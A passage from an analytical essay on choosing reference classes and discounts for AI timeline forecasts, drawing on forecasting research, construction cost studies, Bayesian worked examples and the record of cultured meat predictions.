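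People overestimate the short run by making a different mistake: they picture the finished product and forget the work needed to get there. Hinton did this with radiologists and Musk with robotaxis. Amara was also talking about effects, and the first half of his law, that we overestimate them in the short run, describes AI promoters' impact forecasts fairly well. But most independent forecasters correctly expected little change in growth and employment so far.

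The second half of the law suggests that today's long-run forecasts are too low, which doesn't help a sceptic. It isn't a reliable guide to AI either, since more than half of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected human-level machines too early. The law also gives no dates, so a defender can always say that the long run has not arrived.

### Which long-run claims gain support

The record of short-run forecasts supports extrapolating a measured ability for another year or two. By mid-2028, AI will probably be able to complete checkable programming tasks that take a skilled person a month, even if progress slows to its older rate.

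The record is also a reason to doubt some distant dates. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks. The median expert gave 2050, assuming it happens this century, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Before the survey closed, time horizons had almost reached the level the same experts forecast for the end of 2026. People who keep underestimating progress towards a goal have probably put the goal too far away. How much too far is unclear, because the definition includes many jobs where success is hard to check.

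The evidence supports only part of the AI Futures Project's forecast. AI may well do almost all the coding and optimisation in AI research by the end of 2027. But the forecast also depends on AI choosing research questions as well as the best people do, and the rejected papers and METR's useless tests are evidence that it is still far behind. "Probably in 2027" is therefore too confident, though the speed of progress over the past year makes the forecast much harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

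The forecasting record provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the whole economy within a few years, or whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and Mowshowitz thinks that developing one this quickly would probably kill everyone. Forecasting every benchmark correctly would not show special insight into either claim. The tournament is most relevant here because it found no correlation between accuracy and this kind of view. Its next questions do not resolve until 2030.

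## How should a reference class be chosen?

Two people can both take the outside view on whether AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027 and still disagree, because they chose different past cases. A doubter can cite synthetic biology, where promoters were mostly wrong about products and sales, while a believer can cite computing and communication, where about 80% of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts came true. Philosophers have worried about how to choose the cases since the nineteenth century, and forecasters have tested several ways of doing it.

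### One case in many classes

Every person and event belongs to countless classes, often with different base rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave a classic example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor deciding whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, to Madeira would expect the move to harm him based on the first statistic but help him based on the second.

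Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Under this rule, Smith's doctor should look up statistics for English people with tuberculosis. The advice is sensible, but narrower classes contain fewer people, so their statistics are less reliable, and the rule does not set a threshold for reliability. There may also be no single narrowest class. The doctor might have records of English tuberculosis patients and of elderly tuberculosis patients, but none of patients who are both English and elderly.

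Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the view that a probability is a frequency in a group but also the other main theories, including the view that it is a person's degree of belief. Someone who sets odds by the evidence still has to decide which evidence counts. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always conditional. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are different quantities, so both can be correct without contradiction, but the doctor still has to choose one to act on.

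*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that people who make many predictions at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, but not to solve it for one individual. A hospital with thousands of patients can check whether its predictions come true as often as they should among English patients, elderly patients and any other group it can identify, then correct its predictions for the groups where they don't. Short-run forecasts of AI test results are becoming numerous enough for this kind of check. A forecast that AI will replace the best researchers is a single case, with no large set of similar predictions to check it against.

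### Reference class tennis

The comments on taw's post, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, illustrate the problem. Besides superhuman AI, taw had dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. taw classed it with promises of very long or eternal life, which have always failed. A commenter proposed classing it instead with techniques for reviving people whom doctors would once have given up for dead, such as heart transplants and CPR. The same commenter then objected that these examples all concern the heart, which is a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Someone else put taw's own scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero too, and called this kind of argument "Reference Class Tennis".

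Some outside views are useful despite the deadlock. Another commenter pointed out that each recession looks like the worst ever while it is happening, and that a defeated political party often looks finished until it wins again. People who ignored the details and looked at earlier recessions or elections would have made better predictions. But recessions are much alike, whereas human-level AI differs so much from nuclear fusion or the internet that comparing it with them is only an analogy.

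In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027, proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. He had heard people use the phrase for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and even a feeling that a claim sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The outside view's good reputation came from experiments on reference classes, so people were giving the other methods undeserved credit.

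Kokotajlo complains that when people notice a group is biased towards early dates, they often move its dates later by whatever amount feels right, and usually ignore biases in the other direction. He has no objection to correcting for bias itself. Someone who cites synthetic biology to discount AI forecasts, on the grounds that technology is always overhyped, is doing what he complains about unless they can say which past forecasts the discount comes from.

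Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Another reader thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are several. Kokotajlo's proposal makes the choice of class visible, and someone who has to name a class can expect to be asked why it is the best one, but the proposal doesn't include a method for choosing.

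### Projects with many precedents

The best evidence for the outside view comes from construction, where thousands of finished projects provide data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the method with a story about a team he joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, its curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman says he "idiotically" failed to act on the expert's answer. He adds that the right class was obvious for a curriculum but isn't for a film, where a forecaster could use either the director's earlier films or similar films by other people.

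Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the idea into a procedure. In Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, it has three steps:

1. Find a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how their results were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For the British Department for Transport, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi studied 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels. They found that a rail planner had to add 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance.

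Consultants first used these figures in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25%, for a total of about £320 million. By the Department's figures, a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million had a four-in-five chance. Edinburgh later combined part of the route with another line, and the shortened system that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Because the route changed, the outcome isn't a clean test of the forecast, but it supports the consultants' doubts.

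*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tests the method more broadly, on 107 large projects. Britain made the method compulsory in 2003, and its average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects beat their target for staying within budget by 12%, while American projects, which didn't use the method, fell short by 17%. However, the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury study, because the government no longer held its records of the older projects. Adding money to a budget also reduces overruns even if the project costs just as much. The results are therefore evidence of better forecasts, which is what matters here, but not of lower project costs. Park also reports the objections that managers tend to spend whatever money they have, and that planners may submit lower estimates if they expect someone else to correct them.

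*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers and reports that most studies favour the method. In one study of Turkish building projects, it gave the most accurate forecasts early on, but statistical models did better once the design was finished. In Iceland, a researcher found no clear reason to adopt it for transport projects, probably because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Correcting for optimism can improve a forecast only if the forecaster is too optimistic, so synthetic biology's failures may be a poor reason to discount forecasts from surveys and tournaments, where most forecasts of AI test results were too low.

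Even with good data, the boundaries of the class change the answer. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"*, a May 2026 post on a project management site, describes a study of American transit projects. Planners usually sort these projects by labels such as "light rail" and "metro". The researchers instead grouped them by features such as track length, number of stations and the share of track underground, without using cost or schedule results. This changed the recommended additions to the budget. The post advises planners to justify their classes, try several and report how much the result changes. Since experts can disagree even about which railways are alike, people who compare AI with synthetic biology should expect a much less stable answer.

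Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for a new technology, but argues that this difficulty is less common than managers think, because most projects that are new to an organisation use technology that others know well. For example, a city building its first tram can learn from other cities. His argument doesn't apply to an AI company trying to automate its researchers, because it has no other company to learn from.

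### Listing and weighing analogies

When there is no large set of similar cases, people usually reason from one or two examples. Officials deciding whether to approve an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, compared it only with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more careful way to use such comparisons. They recruited experts by email and sent them descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised so that few would recognise them, with three to six possible outcomes for each. In one conflict, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. In another, a country was threatening to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others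 first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and noted which of the possible outcomes it matched. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert had predicted something else.

| Source of the forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgment | 32% |
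| Experts asked for analogies who could think of none | 34% |
| Experts' closest analogy, all cases | 46% |
| The same, from experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| The same, from experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| The same, from experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The experts did worse when they overrode their own analogies. In 22 cases they predicted an outcome their analogies did not support, and were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies and got 39–40%, so using the closest analogy worked better than pooling them. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

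The study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60% figure rests on 23 forecasts. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who can think of several relevant conflicts may also be better informed, so their accuracy may partly reflect their knowledge and not the method. In separate tests, Green had people play the parties to a conflict, and their decisions matched the real ones 62% of the time. Analogies are therefore better than guessing, but a method based on close study of the case itself can beat them.

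The result still weakens an argument that relies on synthetic biology alone, because experts with a single analogy did only slightly better than experts with none. Predicting how a strike will end is different from predicting a technology, but the likely reason applies to both. People who use only one comparison have usually picked the first that came to mind, and a famous bankruptcy comes to mind easily.

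A forecaster can also weight several past cases by their similarity to the new one. If past case i has result yᵢ and similarity score sᵢ, the forecast is the sum of the sᵢyᵢ divided by the sum of the sᵢ. Suppose a studio has three earlier films that took $40 million, $100 million and $250 million, with similarity scores of 8, 5 and 2. The plain average is $130 million, but the weighted forecast is $88 million, because the biggest hit is the least like the new film.

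Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that similarity-based forecasts of film revenues were better than those from regression models, which estimate how much each feature of a film adds to its takings. They also found that private-equity firms did better by building a class of comparable investments than by relying on a few that the decision maker knew well. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise in which investors expected a return of about 50% on a current deal, then filled in a table of similar deals and found that this was more than double what the most similar ones had earned. The article doesn't report the deal's eventual return, so the exercise shows that the investors were inconsistent but not that they were wrong.

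Film studios have hundreds of past films they could use for comparison, but the head of one major studio told a magazine that he normally used one and had never used more than two.

Similarity scores can also lead back to reference class tennis. Someone who already knows that Zymergen collapsed and distrusts AI companies can easily give synthetic biology and AI a high similarity score. It would be fairer to have people score the similarities without knowing the outcomes, or at least before they learn how much weight the scores will carry.

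### When there is no close precedent

Human-level AI has no good reference class, so Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several. His 2021 report estimated when AI might match people at intellectual work while deliberately ignoring the details of AI research. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists notable mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that scientists are seriously trying to build among the classes used in such estimates.

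Each class gives an estimate, p, of the chance that an effort of that kind will succeed in its first year. Each year of failure then lowers the chance slightly, so after n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1 / (1/p + n). Davidson counted from 1956, when AI became a field, which gives 64 years of failure by 2020. The chance of success by 2036 is then about 9% if p is 1 in 100, about 4% if p is 1 in 300, and about 1.5% if p is 1 in 1,000. After adjusting for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

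This improves on reference class tennis because people who disagree about the class can see how much the disagreement matters. A tenfold difference in p changes the answer by a factor of six. It also avoids taw's mistake of treating a class with no successes as proof that success is almost impossible. But the estimate was a starting point for someone who knew nothing about AI's progress, and people now know a great deal about it. In 2026, measurements such as METR's time horizons should count for far more than the choice between two classes of old inventions.

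One of those classes also shows that an accurate base rate can mislead if the process that produced it has changed. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without proving it, and the history of conjectures before 2026 would have implied a long wait for the next famous proof. AI then began to solve such problems, including this one in November 2026, so proofs no longer came only from human mathematicians.

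Classes based on causes are harder to build, but a 2011 model by James McNerney and colleagues helps. It uses the complexity of a design to explain why some technologies get cheaper much faster than others. In the model, a machine is made of parts, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Engineers try new designs at random and keep those that lower the total. If a part has no effect on the others, the chance that a random new version is cheaper equals its present cost c, and a successful change halves the cost on average. Each attempt therefore lowers the cost by about c²/2, so the cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

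If changing one part forces changes in others, so that d parts change together, a new design helps only if the total cost of all d parts falls. Such improvements become rare much sooner as the design gets better. After t attempts, cost is proportional to t^(−1/d). With a thousand times as many attempts, an independent part becomes about a thousand times cheaper, but a part that changes together with two others becomes only about ten times cheaper.

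The model fits synthetic biology's trouble well, because a new gene in a cell changes what its other genes do. It doesn't fit the training of a language model, which adjusts all of the language model's parameters together to reduce error, rather than relying on random attempts. It does seem relevant to workplaces, since a hospital that wants to use AI for scans may have to change its staffing, insurance and records at the same time. So the connections that made cells hard to engineer are a reason to expect slow effects from AI in hospitals, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in the AI models themselves.

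McKinsey Quarterly gives an example of matching causes. When the music company EMI brought out the first CT scanner in the 1970s, the product seemed to have no precedent. But there were plenty of precedents for a company entering the medical market with little experience of selling to hospitals. Rivals with established sales forces overtook EMI, and it eventually left the market. The magazine chose this single case knowing how it ended, but the reasoning is sound, because a product with new technology can still be likely to fail for familiar reasons.

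### Five rules

These methods suggest five rules for choosing a class to judge AI forecasts by.

1. Choose the class by features that people could see on the day of the forecast. Sorting old projects by their results, as Flyvbjerg and Cowi partly did, is fine, because a planner can still tell whether a new project is a road or a railway before it has cost anything. Nobody can tell on the day whether a technology will go down in history as "hyped".
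2. Include the successes. Kahneman's expert was useful because he remembered both the teams that finished and the teams that gave up. A list of bankrupt companies has no base rate, however long it is.
3. Match the forecaster and the thing forecast. Road and rail estimates need different corrections, and Iceland's hardly needed any. A company's sales forecast and a survey about test scores are at least as different as a road and a railway.
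4. Match the causes of error. If forecasts failed because fermentation was expensive, they are little guide to a product that needs no fermentation.
5. Check that the class would have predicted the case's own past. Go back to an earlier date, use only what people knew then, and see whether the class gives roughly the right answer for the years since.

The rules conflict, because matching the forecaster, the subject and the cause leaves fewer cases in the class, the same problem as with Reichenbach's narrowest class. Forecasts by AI companies about their own software a few months ahead are a very close match, for example, but there are only a handful of them. Where the strict class is too small, it makes sense to try a broader one as well and to trust the answer more if both agree.

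The last rule is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Anyone applying it in December 2026 already knows how the AI forecasts of the past four years turned out, and can reject classes until one fits those results. A stricter version would be to write down now what each class implies for 2027 and score them all when that year ends.

### Five candidates

People arguing about AI usually use one of five reference classes. General-purpose technologies (the fourth row of the table), such as steam power and electricity, spread through most of the economy and lead to many further inventions.

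| Class | Main fault | What it gets right about AI | What it gets wrong about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | People chose it because its companies failed, and nearly all its forecasters were promoters | Promoters expected effects on hospitals, roads and offices too early | Independent forecasts of test results and mathematics were mostly too low |
| All hyped technologies | The label seldom sticks to successes | Promoters' claims deserve suspicion | It has no usable failure rate, and would have led people to expect less progress and revenue than AI achieved |
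| Computing | People chose it because it succeeded, and its best forecasts concern chips | Measured trends in cost and performance tend to continue | Chess took 40 years instead of 10, and humanlike computers did not arrive around 2010 |
| General-purpose technologies | The label usually comes after success | Growth and employment have changed little so far | AI has spread through some kinds of work much faster than electricity did |
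| AI's own record | The direction of error changed around 2022, and few long-run forecasts have resolved | It separates promoters from independents and capability from impact | The record up to 2021 gave no warning that independent forecasts would become too low |

Synthetic biology is a better reference class than its critics might think, if it includes the successes. The field's three best-known companies collapsed, but four of the six products on Christopher Voigt's 2020 list lasted. The class is useful for one kind of AI forecast, a promoter's prediction that a product will change some physical or heavily regulated activity by a certain date. Synthetic biology forecasts share with these predictions the type of forecaster, the subject and several causes of error, but they share none of these with a survey of researchers about AI's mathematical ability.

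The class of all hyped technologies has more cases but is less useful, because it has no clear test for membership. A sceptic could set a test in advance, but the class would then probably include the internet, mobile phones and solar power along with fusion and biofuels, and its average outcome would be much less discouraging.

Of the four outside classes, computing has the closest causal connection to AI, since AI runs on computer chips and falling chip costs make its answers cheaper. But it is much easier to forecast what a computer will cost than what it will be able to do, as Hans Moravec's mistake about humanlike computers showed. Computing therefore supports extending a measured trend, but offers little support for guesses about what will happen when the trend reaches some level.

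General-purpose technologies have the opposite selection problem to hyped ones, because economists usually give them that label after they have succeeded. In 2005 the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24, from the domestication of plants to the internet. They included biotechnology and nanotechnology, which had not yet transformed much. So even this list relied partly on forecasts, including one about biotechnology, the parent field of synthetic biology.

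The class is most informative about how long a technology takes to spread. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half by 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before motors paid off. Delays like this are why Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. AI has spread much faster in programming, where it was writing nearly half of surveyed developers' new code less than four years after ChatGPT came out. But programmers can start using a new tool in an afternoon without redesigning their workplace, so electricity may still be a good guide to AI in factories and hospitals.

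AI's own record follows the rules best. It has the same forecasters, the same kinds of question and mostly the same causes of error, and it includes hits as well as misses. But someone still has to decide how far back to go, which raises the reference class problem again on a smaller scale. Forecasts from 1956 to 1973 mostly overestimated progress, while those made since 2022 have mostly underestimated it. The older forecasts also come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in one well-known collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or the subjects of a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

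The full record would have failed the fifth rule. Someone in 2021 who relied on the early optimism would have pushed every date later, just before progress beat most independent forecasts. The forecasts researchers made in 2016 later proved too early about as often as too late, so someone who relied on them would have expected no particular bias and also been wrong. A forecaster who used only the most recent few years would have done better in 2026, because independent forecasts that were too low in 2025 were mostly too low again. That is one success, and the recent record could fail in the same way the next time the pace changes.

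The best class therefore depends on the forecast. For a panel's prediction of next year's test scores, AI's recent record is the obvious choice, and synthetic biology should get almost no weight. For an AI company's promise to halve the cost of developing a drug by 2030, the companies that tried to engineer yeast are a close match, and so are earlier general-purpose technologies that took decades to change how people worked. For the forecast that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027, the recent record is a good guide to the coding involved, but none of the five classes helps much in predicting whether AI will choose good research questions.

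## How large a discount follows?

Discounting a forecast can mean moving its date later or lowering the odds that the event will ever happen. People who cite synthetic biology tend to conflate the two, though they require different calculations and have different consequences for planning.

### Stretching a date

If progress runs at a fraction r of the forecast pace, an event predicted n months ahead arrives after n / r months. The AI Futures Project first judged that progress was running at 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, twelve predicted months would take 12 / 0.65, or about 18.5 months. They would take 16 months at the 75% it reported in July 2026, and about 13 to 17 months at the 70–90% it reported in August.

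Lifland and Kokotajlo stretched their own scenario this way. It showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end was 33 months away. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then pushed the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly than before.

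Dividing by 0.65 assumes a constant shortfall, but as that second adjustment shows, the shortfall changed. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic to put that one measure five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone still dividing by 0.65 was using a February figure that its source had since revised twice.

### Late or never

In early 2019 Eat Just said it would sell cultured chicken nuggets in Asia that year. It took about twice as long as promised, selling them in Singapore in December 2020. In June 2022 the company broke ground on a Singapore factory that was due to open in early 2023 but never did. Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, reports that the factory's unused equipment will be auctioned on 15 December.

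Both promises missed their deadlines, but the first should have been given a later date and the second a lower probability. Anders Sandberg made this distinction in a comment on Dullaghan's tally of cultured meat predictions, suggesting that the forecasters had made a "rate mistake" but were perhaps not wrong about the eventual outcome.

When a deadline passes, nobody can tell whether the predicted event is late or will never happen, but waiting gives some information. Suppose a company head says that something will happen in twelve months. Assume a 30% chance that it never happens, and otherwise a delay equally likely to fall anywhere between one and three times the stated period, which is Todd's rule of thumb for AI company leaders.

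| Months since the claim | Chance it has happened | If it hasn't, chance it never will |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 30% |
| 18 | 17.5% | 36% |
| 24 | 35% | 46% |
| 30 | 52.5% | 63% |
| 36 | 70% | 100% |

The third column is 30% divided by the share of claims still outstanding, so after 24 months it is 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. In this invented case every claim misses its deadline, yet 70% come true within three years. An accurate failure rate measured at the deadline can therefore be a bad guide to how many claims will have come true two years later.

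The 30% is a guess, and the sharp cut-off at 36 months is artificial, but leaving "never" out altogether would flatter the promoters.

### Weighing two classes

The second kind of discount lowers a probability. Suppose that when a promoter claims something will happen by a stated date, the claim belongs to one of two classes. In class S, claims come true on time at the cultured meat rate of 10 in 90, or about 11%. In class A, the assumed rate is 60%. Suppose also that each claim succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that each class starts with a weight of 50%.

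Suppose five AI claims resolve and one is a hit. Bayes' rule multiplies each class's starting weight by the probability of this result in that class, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The hit could have been any of the five claims, but this multiplies the probability by five in both classes, so it cancels out.

- Under S, one hit and four misses have a probability of 1/9 × (8/9)⁴ = 0.0694.
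- Under A, they have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.0154.
- The new weight on S is 0.0694 / (0.0694 + 0.0154) = 82%.
- The next claim comes true with probability 0.82 × 0.11 + 0.18 × 0.60, or about 20%.

With three hits in five, the probabilities become (1/9)³ × (8/9)² = 0.0011 under S and 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.0346 under A. The weight on S falls to 3%, and the next claim has about a 59% chance of being a hit.

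Each hit multiplies the odds in favour of A over S by 5.4 (0.6 / 0.111, the probability of a hit under A divided by that under S), and each miss divides them by 2.2 (0.889 / 0.4, the probability of a miss under S divided by that under A). One hit counts for about as much as two misses because hits are so rare in class S.

No evidence supports the starting weight of 50%, so the table below shows the results for other starting weights. Each cell gives the chance that the next claim comes true, with the weight on S in brackets.

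| Starting weight on S | Before any AI claim resolves | After one hit in five | After three hits in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 34% (53%) | 60% (1%) |
| 50% | 36% | 20% (82%) | 59% (3%) |
| 80% | 21% | 14% (95%) | 55% (11%) |
| 95% | 14% | 12% (99%) | 42% (37%) |

The starting weight on the synthetic biology comparison matters a lot while AI forecasts have no track record or a poor one. After three correct forecasts in five, people who began at 20% and at 80% end up five points apart, and only someone who started out almost certain of the comparison still gives it much weight.

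One in five of the settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger's list came true, so 20% is a fair first guess at the chance that a bold, dated promise from an AI company's chief executive will be kept. That figure is too low for more ordinary predictions, because the ledger covers the most striking claims.

The assumed 60% needs a check too. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The report chooses and grades its own predictions, but 48% is the stricter of the two figures. Using it for class A moves the forecast after one hit in five from 20% to 24%, and the forecast after three hits in five from 59% to 47%. Once the evidence favours A, the forecast is close to whatever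 rate was assumed for A.

By contrast, the cultured meat rate hardly matters. Five of the ten hits were doubtful, but using 5 in 90 instead of 10 in 90 still gives 20% after one hit in five. A lower rate makes each class S claim less likely to succeed, but it also makes the one hit stronger evidence against class S, and the two effects cancel almost exactly.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If three AI claims came true because of one jump in programming ability, they amount to something closer to a single hit. One hit and two misses give S a weight of 48% and the next claim a chance of 37%, where counting three separate hits gave 59%. A sceptic who suspects that AI's successes are all the same success has a real argument here, and it is a better one than the bankruptcy of Zymergen. (The argument works for misses as well.)

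Using synthetic biology as a second reference class is worthwhile only when few AI claims of the relevant kind have resolved. With 69 scored predictions of that kind, one can use their success rate directly.

### When the correction runs upward

The discount doesn't apply to forecasts from people who have been guessing too low. For example, in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030.

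The best model in April had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and reaching eight hours takes log₂(8 / 1.5), or 2.4, doublings. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, that takes 17 months, until September 2027. From the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May, only 1.4 doublings are needed, which takes until February 2027. These dates are two or three years before the panel's, even at the older rate.

A sceptic who treated the panel like a biotechnology company and divided its forecast period by 0.65 would have predicted a date in the early 2030s. This would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The panel's members had nothing to sell, and their last several forecasts had been too low.

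It is harder to say how far upward to correct forecasts. AI solved a famous open problem in about 6% of the time that researchers had forecast in December 2024. Applying that ratio to the panel's median date of 2050 for general agreement that AGI exists would shrink the remaining 24 years to about 17 months and put AGI in the autumn of 2027. Nothing in the evidence supports that step, because much of the work in the panel's definition of AGI is harder to check than a proof. Correcting the rate of a measured trend, as in the time horizon example, is safer than shortening every forecast in proportion to the latest error.

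Forecasters who correct themselves can also count one surprise twice. When Daniel Kokotajlo brought his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers forward to mid-2028, two of the reasons the AI Futures Project gave relied on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results helped to cut the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by the model in general to lower the horizon needed to replace programmers from three years of work to one. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which would take about six months at the new rate. Both changes may be right, but someone who thought Opus 4.6 was unusually good by chance would have to undo both.

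A similar worry applies to counting people who have changed their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists people who shortened theirs after METR's report on Anthropic, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Since they were responding to the same report, their changes are not independent pieces of evidence.

Small forecasting errors justify only small corrections, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. After forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey proved too high on a software benchmark, Epoch AI's analyst thought forecasters as a group should not change their views much.

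### The cultured meat forecast that may have gone too far

Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (Neil Dullaghan and Linch Zhang, 2022) cites Dullaghan's earlier tally of failed promises about cultured meat as proof that companies' predictions were too optimistic. For its own forecasts, Rethink Priorities paid five highly ranked Metaculus forecasters and one cultured meat scientist to spend 15 hours each on a list of questions. World production of meat and seafood is about 545 million tonnes a year.

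| Cultured meat sold in a year | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 tonnes | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million tonnes | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 50 million tonnes | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

In 2025 The Unjournal, a non-profit that pays experts to review research in public, published two evaluations of the forecast. The reviewers were David Manheim, an economist and forecaster, and Estere Seinkmane, a biologist who works on growing food from cells. Both thought well of it, giving it 85 and 70 out of 100, but found it too pessimistic.

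Some of their reasons concern method. The panel's estimates were pooled by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which pulls the result towards the doubters. If two of six forecasters say 40% and four say 2%, the simple average is 15%, but the pooled figure is 6%. Something like this happened on the largest question, where two forecasters gave more than 40% and the published figure was 9%. Manheim also found that a table in the panel's reading overstated one estimate of the cost of a growth factor, a protein that makes cells multiply, a thousandfold. One of the report's writers agreed it looked like a typing error but doubted it had changed the results much.

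Other objections are about what the forecast left out. Manheim argued that the panel read the cost studies behind it too much like predictions. The studies estimated what cultured meat would cost under stated conditions, and their highest prices used the costs at the time. Manheim argued that the studies also assumed cheap meat for everyone, whereas a company might start with expensive pâté or salmon, as Tesla started with a sports car. Seinkmane thought the inputs were out of date. The panel had given a 52% chance that the field would have more than 250 researchers in 2036, and Seinkmane believed the field had passed that number by 2025.

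Manheim accepted the panel's near-term view, that sales would not reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031, but called the 46% for 2051 far too low. One would expect this pattern from an overcorrection. A record of missed launch dates is good evidence about the next few launch dates, but much weaker evidence about the industry in thirty years, when most of today's companies will be gone and their ingredients may be orders of magnitude cheaper.

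Manheim also complained that the forecast reduced charitable funding and so may have helped make itself true. Promoters' forecasts can instead attract money that makes them less wrong.

However, the evaluators' verdict is an opinion about a date 25 years away, and events since the verdict have favoured the sceptics. Manheim expected significant news over the following year as factories came online, including one owned by Believer Meats. Calcalist reports that Believer finished a plant in North Carolina designed for 12,000 tonnes a year and shut down within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Cultivated Meat Company Gets US Bankruptcy Recognition* (2026) reports that its American subsidiary is in liquidation. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) attributes the decline to high costs, slow regulators, wary consumers and the difficulty of scaling up, much the same problems that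 caused the yeast companies to fail.

Some evidence points the other way. Harvey (2026), in *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*, reports that a rival wants to buy the plant. Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute, which promotes the industry, still argues in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (Friedrich, 2026) that costs have fallen by orders of magnitude. Friedrich has an obvious interest, but he also made one of the few correct predictions in Dullaghan's collection. The cost model that Reinstein (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Workshop*, presented to specialists in May puts the price of a kilogram in 2036 anywhere from under $20, where cultured meat would be a viable business, to over $100, where it would be a delicacy.

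The panel's forecast looks about right for 2031, but it is too early to judge the one for 2051. Dullaghan and Zhang also listed in advance what would change their minds, and anyone applying a discount could do the same. Dullaghan wanted to see a public demonstration of batches above 1,000 tonnes within two years, and none took place. Zhang wanted credible prices below $100 a kilogram, and companies now claim less than $20, though they haven't published all their data.

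### A later date and an early precaution

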